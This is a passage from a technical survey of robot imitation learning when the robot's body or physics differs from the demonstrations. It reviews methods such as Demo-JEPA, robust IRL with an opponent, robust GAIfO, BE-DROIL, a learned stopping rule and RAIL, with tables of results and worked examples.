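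The shared commands also have limits. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, point out that the same hand movement can have different effects on different robots, because a new gripper changes how the robot touches an object. UniLatent's arms all had simple two-jaw grippers, and its designers expect hands with many fingers to need more work.

### Planning toward translated goals

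*Demo-JEPA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the learner a video of another robot doing the task and translates what happens into goals for the learner's own body. A world model predicts how the learner's actions will change the embedding of its camera image. A second network, the Dreamer Predictor, takes the learner's current image and two frames from the video and predicts the embedding the learner should reach next.

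To choose what to do, the robot samples many action sequences, uses the world model to predict where each would lead, and samples again near the best ones. It moves on to the next part of the video only after getting close enough to the current goal, so a slower robot doesn't fall behind the demonstration.

The Dreamer Predictor learns from matched videos of both robots. In simulation, He and colleagues made these videos by replaying a Sawyer's hand movements on a Franka. For the real robots, a UR5e and a Franka, they recorded each robot separately and matched frames by task progress, much as XIRL does. They tested the Franka on three groups of tasks. It had matched videos and its own recorded actions for the familiar tasks, only the videos for the second group, and neither for the new tasks.

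The table gives average success rates in percent, in simulation and on the real robot. VPP and XSkill are earlier methods; VPP uses predicted video features, and XSkill uses a library of learned skills. Demo-DP keeps the Dreamer Predictor but replaces the planner with Diffusion Policy, the cloning method tested earlier on noisy starting positions.

| Method | Familiar tasks | Videos only | New tasks |
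|---|---|---|---|
| VPP | 47 / 65 | 28 / 53 | 4 / 0 |
| XSkill | 39 / 45 | 17 / 40 | 3 / 5 |
| Diffusion Policy | 23 / 53 | not reported | not reported |
| Demo-DP | 28 / 65 | 44 / 73 | 20 / 15 |
| Demo-JEPA | 31 / 43 | 45 / 55 | 36 / 25 |
| Planner with the Franka's true future as its goal | 34 / 55 | 55 / 58 | 42 / 28 |

(For Demo-DP on new tasks in simulation, the paper prints an average of 18%, but its four success rates average 20%.)

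Demo-DP and Demo-JEPA start from the same translated goals, so comparing them shows what the planner adds to cloning. On the real robot, cloning does better on the first two groups. The planner does better on new tasks, clearly in simulation but less certainly on the real robot, where it had 10 successes to cloning's 6 in 40 runs. He and colleagues did not test a learned reward, so their results compare only cloning and planning.

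In the bottom row, the planner used goals taken from the Franka's own successful runs, which would not be available in normal use, and still completed only 42% of the new tasks in simulation. Demo-JEPA comes fairly close to that, so more of its failures come from the weak world model and planner than from the translation between bodies. Some translation is still essential, because the planner failed on every task when it used the source robot's embeddings directly as goals.

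### What it takes to run on the new body

Success rates don't show how much preparation each method needs, and Domae and colleagues want researchers to report it alongside them. The methods in this section differ a great deal:

| Method | Demonstrations | Experience on the learner's body | Link between the bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL | States from one expert | Random movement, then practice | Shared state variables, or a subset chosen by hand |
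| XIRL | Successful videos from several bodies | Practice with camera images | Comparable stages of the task |
| LfCD-GRIP | States from a limited expert | Practice, in simulation for the real arm | Shared states and a clear goal |
| UniLatent | Images and hand commands from the source robot | None in simulation, ten demonstrations per task on the real robot | Models of both robots, paired images and shared hand commands |
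| Demo-JEPA | A video of each task | Recorded movements with actions | Matched videos of both robots |

UniLatent needs the least from the target robot, but only because it relies on existing, accurate models of both arms. XIRL does not need such models, but its robot has to practise for hundreds of thousands of steps. That much practice usually has to happen in a simulator, which needs a model of the robot anyway.

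Domae and colleagues also sorted 21 robot-learning systems or groups of methods by where most of the work remained on a new robot. They put none under stopping safely and recovering from failures. They attribute this to a lack of research, not to the problem being solved.

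## Deploying in dynamics that were never available in training

Most of the methods covered so far that coped with changed dynamics either practised in the new environment or trained on several sampled dynamics. Often neither is possible. A surgical robot can't practise on patients, and nobody can list in advance every way a road may differ from the one in the recordings. A learner can then prepare for the worst plausible dynamics, rely on a conventional controller for part of the correction, stop, or adapt after it detects a change.

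### What unknown expert dynamics cost the learner

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that trains and acts in its own environment but has no information about the expert's dynamics. The learner has only a record of how often the expert visited each state, and it uses maximum-entropy IRL to match those frequencies. The true reward depends only on the state.

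They compared this learner with one whose expert had acted in the learner's own environment, and proved that their returns differ by at most

γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · d(T_L, T_E).

Here γ is the discount factor, R_max is the largest absolute reward per step, and T_L and T_E are the learner's and the expert's dynamics. The distance d is the sum of the absolute differences between their next-state probabilities, taken at the state and action where that sum is largest. It lies between 0 and 2.

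Suppose γ = 0.9, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the change in environment never moves more than 1% of the probability to different next states, so d = 0.02. The bound is then 0.9 × 1 / 0.01 × 0.02 = 1.8, in a problem where returns range from −10 to 10. Once d passes about 0.22, the bound exceeds 20, the largest possible difference between two returns, and is no longer informative. In a deterministic system such as the cart from the first section, any change in motor strength, however small, makes the same push move the cart to a different position, so d is 2.

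The loss occurs because a learner that matches the expert's visits also matches the expert's return. If the expert worked under worse conditions than the learner, the learner reproduces the lower return those conditions caused.

For example, suppose an agent chooses once between two doors and then stays in the room behind the door, earning 1 per step in the good room and −1 in the bad one. The expert always picks the good door, but in its environment that door leads to the bad room 10% of the time. The learner's doors always work. To match how often the expert ends up in each room, the learner has to pick the bad door 10% of the time. With γ = 0.9, its return is then 7.2, compared with 9 if it always picked the good door.

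This example shows only that the loss can grow in proportion to d. It does not show that the bound is tight, as Viano and colleagues claim it does. The loss is 1.8, a tenth of the bound of 18, because it has only one of the bound's two factors of 1/(1 − γ).

The bound also assumes that the learner can match the expert's record. The paper gives a matrix-rank test for this, but the test can accept impossible cases because it allows negative probabilities. Suppose button A leads to room 1 with probability 0.4 and button B with probability 0.6, while the expert's buttons always led to room 1. Pressing A with probability −2 and B with probability 3 solves the learner's equations, so the test accepts a match that no policy can achieve.

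### An opponent that sometimes takes over

The robust version of the algorithm blames the expert's bad luck on an opponent. During training, the opponent chooses the action with probability 1 − α, and the learner's policy, called the player, chooses it otherwise. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Calculate how often the player and opponent together visit each state in the learner's environment.
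2. Raise the reward of states that the expert visited more often than they did, and lower the reward of states that it visited less often.
3. Solve a game in which the player maximizes this reward plus a randomness bonus, and the opponent minimizes it.

After training, the player acts without the opponent. With the two doors and 1 − α = 0.1, the opponent picks the bad door whenever it is in control. That accounts for all of the expert's visits to the bad room, so the player can always pick the good door, and the loss falls to zero.

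The general bound for the robust algorithm has an additional term of 2(1 − α) · R_max / (1 − γ)², so it is looser than the bound for ordinary IRL. The proof that an opponent helps applies only to the example.

The experiments used four grid worlds with a simple reward and one with a more complicated reward. Each action moved the agent one cell or, with some probability, sent it to a random cell. Viano and colleagues varied this noise from 0 to 20% for the expert and from 0 to 10% for the learner. As the expert's noise rose above the learner's, ordinary IRL's return fell, while the robust version's return stayed much closer to the best policy's. When the expert had little noise and the learner had some, the robust version sometimes did slightly worse than ordinary IRL. In that case the expert's demonstrations contained no extra noise for the opponent to account for, and the player had trained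 against interference that did not occur.

If the opponent is too weak, the return still falls in proportion to the mismatch, and if it is too strong, the player becomes overcautious. The paper recommends setting 1 − α to about half the estimated distance d, which requires at least a rough idea of the expert's dynamics. Its main comparisons use the best-performing value of α, so they show results for a well-chosen opponent strength.

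### Training in an inaccurate simulator

Robotics labs usually have the opposite problem, because the expert's environment is the real one, where the finished policy must work, and the learner has to practise in a simulator with slightly wrong physics. *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2022) adapts the opponent to this case in a robust version of GAIfO, the form of GAIL that needs no expert actions.

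At each step in the simulator, the opponent's action replaces the player's with probability 1 − α. The player trains as in GAIfO, while the opponent learns to make the transitions look unlike the expert's. As with noisy demonstrations, the policy gets practice at recovering from disturbances, but here they occur during the learner's training and are chosen to be harmful.

The tests used five simulated robots. The standard version of each served as the "real" robot and supplied ten demonstrations without actions. In the training simulator, the robot's mass or joint friction was between half and twice the "real" value. After about 3 million training steps, the experimenters froze the policy and scored it on the "real" robot.

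Robust GAIfO transferred better overall than plain GAIfO, the only baseline. Its best version beat plain GAIfO in 36 of 40 combinations of robot and simulator setting. The exceptions were Hopper with too little friction in the simulator and Swimmer with too little mass. Its policies also held up better than plain GAIfO's under further changes to mass and friction at test time. The paper reports the scores as curves.

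This count favors the robust method because it compares the best of seven opponent strengths, chosen by their scores on the real robot, with a single baseline. Viano and colleagues reran a separate navigation task with new random seeds and found no sign that this selection had inflated the results there. But the robust version also won on all five robots when the simulator was exactly right, so some of its advantage does not come from handling simulator errors. The opponent may simply improve GAIfO's training.

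Choosing α this way also requires running each candidate policy on the real robot. This involves far less interaction with the robot than training on it, but it could still break something. The paper suggests instead running a known safe policy in both the simulator and the real environment and using the difference to estimate the simulator's error.

The theory does not cover these robots, so the evidence for the method on them comes from the tests. The theory requires the real dynamics to match the simulator's with probability α and otherwise to produce a result that another action could have produced in the simulator. MuJoCo is deterministic, so a heavier robot nearly always reaches a slightly different state, and the requirement fails for every α above zero. The theory also treats the mismatch as an opponent that occasionally takes over, which is a poor model of a motor that is always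 five times too strong.

### Worst-case cloning from recordings alone

Without a simulator, the learner has only recordings from one environment. Agrawal and colleagues, whose tests of BC under changed physics came up earlier, compared two methods for this case. One is distributionally robust behavioral cloning (DRBC), which Panaganti and colleagues introduced in 2023. The other is their own method, BE-DROIL. Both methods consider all dynamics within some distance of the recorded ones, and minimize

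the largest value of E_T[ℓ(π(s), π_E(s))] over those dynamics T,

where π_E is the expert's policy, ℓ is the cloning error, and E_T averages over the states the expert would visit under T.

This objective prepares the clone for the states that changed physics would produce, but it doesn't change the correct action in any state. On the cart, an exact copy of the expert has zero loss under every T, even if the set of dynamics includes b = 5, where the copy diverges. As with noisy demonstrations, the clone can learn to copy the expert's rule more accurately but not to adapt it to new physics.

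Agrawal and colleagues argue that DRBC is too pessimistic, because its worst case can be a distribution of states that the expert could not produce under any dynamics. BE-DROIL adds the flow constraints from the first section, which the paper calls the balance equation. It applies them to triples of state, action and next state, so the algorithm never needs to know the changed dynamics explicitly. Training alternates between two steps:

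1. Find the weights on the recorded transitions that make the clone's average error as large as possible, within the constraints.
2. Train the clone to reduce the weighted error.

A transition gets a large weight if the clone does badly in that state or if the transition leads toward states where it does badly. For each transition, the algorithm calculates

e = ℓ + γ · Q(next state) − Q(current state and action),

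where Q is a learned function that enforces the flow constraints. The weight is max(0, 1 + artanh(2e/τ)), and τ sets the price of moving away from the recorded distribution. At e/τ = 0.3 the weight is about 1.7, and at −0.3 it is about 0.3.

Reweighting can't put weight on a state that isn't in the recordings. If the clone fits every recorded action exactly, reweighting can't improve that fit. It can help only if the clone fits the recordings imperfectly or if the weights change how the network extrapolates.

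The size of the set is also hard to choose on theoretical grounds. If the changed dynamics shift at most a fraction ρ′ of the probability of each transition, the occupancy measure can shift by up to ρ′/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a 1% change in the dynamics raises this bound to 1, which allows a completely different occupancy measure.

BE-DROIL kept the highest returns on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant as the physics moved away from normal. DRBC's returns fell more than BE-DROIL's but less than BC's. On HalfCheetah, BE-DROIL did best when the back joint became stiffer, but its returns fell more than DRBC's when damping or friction increased. Agrawal and colleagues had tuned BE-DROIL only on Ant, while DRBC used separate settings for each robot. They say small adjustments to BE-DROIL mostly close the gap on HalfCheetah.

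It is unclear how much of the gain over BC comes from the worst-case objective, because BE-DROIL also used a different kind of policy network, a different learning rate and larger batches. Running it with the size of the set reduced to zero would isolate the effect, but the paper does not include that test. The paper also does not discuss whether robustness reduces performance when the physics stays normal. Some reduction is likely when the clone can't match the expert in every state, because extra weight on rare states leaves less for the states where the expert spends most of its time.

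### Leaving part of the correction to a controller

Some existing controllers can compensate for unexpected forces without learning a task. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) combines one with a cloned policy. The policy chooses what the system should do under a known model, and the controller adds a correction that keeps the real system close to the model's prediction.

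TaSIL trains the clone by penalizing differences from the expert, both in its actions and in how those actions change with the state. On the cart, it would penalize a clone that correctly pushes −0.5 at x = 1 but whose push changes with x at the wrong rate there. The controller has three parts. A predictor estimates where the system should be, an adaptation rule turns the prediction error into an estimate of the unknown force, and a filter removes fast fluctuations before the correction reaches the motors.

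Suppose a steady wind adds 0.1 to the cart's position at every step. The model predicts a move from 1 to 0.5, but the cart arrives at 0.6. The controller treats the extra 0.1 as the effect of an outside force and subtracts it from later pushes. The cart would come to rest near the mark instead of at 0.2, where the expert's rule alone would leave it, even if this wind never occurred in training.

The guarantee splits the distance between the real system and the expert's run into two parts:

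total gap ≤ ρ_clone + ρ_controller.

The first term covers the clone's errors under the known model and shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The second covers model errors, random disturbances and different starting states, and more demonstrations do not reduce it. Gahlawat and colleagues assume that the expert's policy makes nearby runs of the model converge, that the unknown forces grow no faster than a known limit, and that the effect of the motors is known exactly. The last assumption excludes the cart with the stronger motor, because the effect of its push is unknown.

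They tested the combination on one simulated system with four state variables, using 20 demonstrations. The cloned policy worked under the known model but became unstable when they added unknown forces and noise. With the controller, the system stayed close to the expert's run. This is an easy case because the system has a separate input for each state variable, so the controller can oppose any force directly. A walking robot can't do that, since no joint torque directly pushes its body sideways while it is in the air. They also didn't compare the combination with any other robust method.

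### Stopping when the recordings leave the action open

A policy that cannot handle new dynamics could at least stop before it does damage. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) gives the learner recordings of the same expert in the training and test environments, but only the training recordings include the expert's actions. The learner never practises in either environment. A car company, for example, might have full data from its own fleet but only dashcam footage from a new city.

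It has to produce a policy and a stopping rule that satisfy two conditions for a small ε:

- Completeness: in the training environment, the policy stops before the end of a run with probability at most ε.
- Soundness: in the test environment, the policy's expected cost before stopping exceeds the expert's, under the same stopping rule, by at most ε.

A policy that never moves is sound, and a policy that never stops is complete, so each condition is easy without the other.

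Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, starts with all the policies in a chosen class that match every recorded action. It picks one to run and a few others as validators, then stops at the first state where any validator would act differently from the running policy. For example, the cart policies u = −0.5x and u = −0.5|x| give the same action as long as x is positive. At b = 5, the first push takes the cart to −1.5, where one policy pushes 0.75 and the other −0.75, so the cart stops there.

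Using every compatible policy as a validator would make the cart stop too often, since some policy in a large class will disagree almost anywhere. Goel and colleagues show that a few validators are enough. If K validators and one challenger are drawn at random from the same distribution of policies, then by symmetry the challenger alone disagrees first in at most 1/(K + 1) of runs. Nine validators therefore miss the earliest disagreement at most 10% of the time. The algorithm uses the recordings from the test environment to find a distribution of validators that works against every possible challenger, including the expert.

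For deterministic policies and n recordings of each kind, both the stopping rate in training and the excess cost in testing, as a share of the largest possible cost of a run, are at most proportional to

√(log |Π| / n),

apart from logarithmic factors, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The length of the run doesn't appear, although a longer run may have a larger maximum cost. The constants are large. With 1,000 policies, 95% confidence and 29,000 recordings of each kind, the full theorem limits the stopping rate to about 7% and the excess cost to about 28% of the maximum. For policies that act at random, the guaranteed rates are slower.

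Soundness compares the policy with the expert, who follows the same rule in both environments. If that rule fails under the new dynamics, a sound policy may fail too. The paper extends the result to experts who behave differently in the test environment, but the bound then depends on how well a single policy can agree with both behaviors. On the cart, no single rule can apply pushes of both −0.5 and −0.1 at x = 1, so the bound is useless there. The main theorem also doesn't limit how often the policy stops in the test environment, or guarantee that stopping is safe. A car can't stop acting on a freeway, so Goel and colleagues also analyze a version that hands control to the expert instead.

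They tested that version on a simulated lunar lander. The training environment had no wind, and the test environment had a steady wind and a stronger initial push. With 30 recordings from each environment and three validators, the lander rarely handed over control in training but often did in the wind, where the handovers helped it perform better than an ordinary clone. The experiment used a simpler way to choose validators than the theorem requires. Any handover to a competent expert would produce some of the improvement, so a useful comparison would be handing over equally often at random times.

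### Detecting a shift and learning from it

When stopping is impractical and no expert is available to take over, the policy has to keep learning during deployment. In *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, Yoon and Seo (2026) propose RAIL, which prepares a clone before deployment and updates it only after detecting unfamiliar states.

Before deployment, RAIL supplements the expert's recordings with others of mixed quality, some from random policies. A discriminator d estimates how expert-like each state-action pair is, and the cloned policy trains on every pair with weight d/(1 − d). A pair with d = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, and one with d = 0.2 gets 0.25.

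The table shows the policies' scores before any online learning, with random noise of increasing standard deviation added to the state. Each cell lists the scores for BC, Stable-BC and RAIL, in that order. Stable-BC, Mehta and colleagues' method from the first section, is designed to make the cloned policy's errors shrink over time. A score of 100 is roughly expert performance.

| Robot | No noise | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
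|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 95.0 / 94.6 / 94.5 | 61.5 / 82.5 / 85.3 | 36.0 / 61.5 / 77.1 | 10.5 / 47.0 / 62.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 92.4 / 93.3 / 93.3 | 49.0 / 74.1 / 89.3 | 24.9 / 61.0 / 74.1 | 6.0 / 19.5 / 49.6 |
| Walker2d | 109.3 / 108.4 / 108.8 | 65.8 / 73.5 / 86.2 | 21.2 / 51.8 / 69.6 | 1.3 / 24.4 / 48.6 |
| Ant | 92.9 / 91.8 / 92.6 | 39.2 / 52.5 / 68.2 | 21.8 / 25.6 / 48.7 | 5.6 / 18.8 / 38.7 |

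Without noise, RAIL scores at most half a point lower than BC, and on HalfCheetah it scores almost a point higher. At the highest noise level, RAIL keeps 42% to 66% of its noise-free score, while BC keeps 11% or less. However, RAIL had far more data than BC, and the extra recordings covered many states that an expert rarely visits. Stable-BC is a useful check because it improves considerably on BC without the extra recordings.

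During deployment, RAIL estimates how likely each state is under the original recordings. If the estimate stays below a threshold for more than 20 steps, RAIL collects the new states and the policy's own actions, updates the discriminator, and clones those actions with the new weights. Yoon and Seo compared this with GAIL and with BC that treated all of its own actions as correct, starting all three from RAIL's trained policy. RAIL improved most, GAIL improved less, and BC got worse because it learned from its own mistakes. Updating only after a detected shift gave better results than updating all the time and cut training time by about 54%.

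These tests changed the noise but not the physics. Yoon and Seo limit their claims to unfamiliar states, arguing that the robot usually stays the same. With new physics, the update could reinforce the wrong actions. At b = 5, the detector would probably flag the cart's jump to −1.5. But the pair (1, −0.5) matches the expert's recordings exactly, so the discriminator would still score it highly, and the clone would train on the same push that had sent the cart off course.
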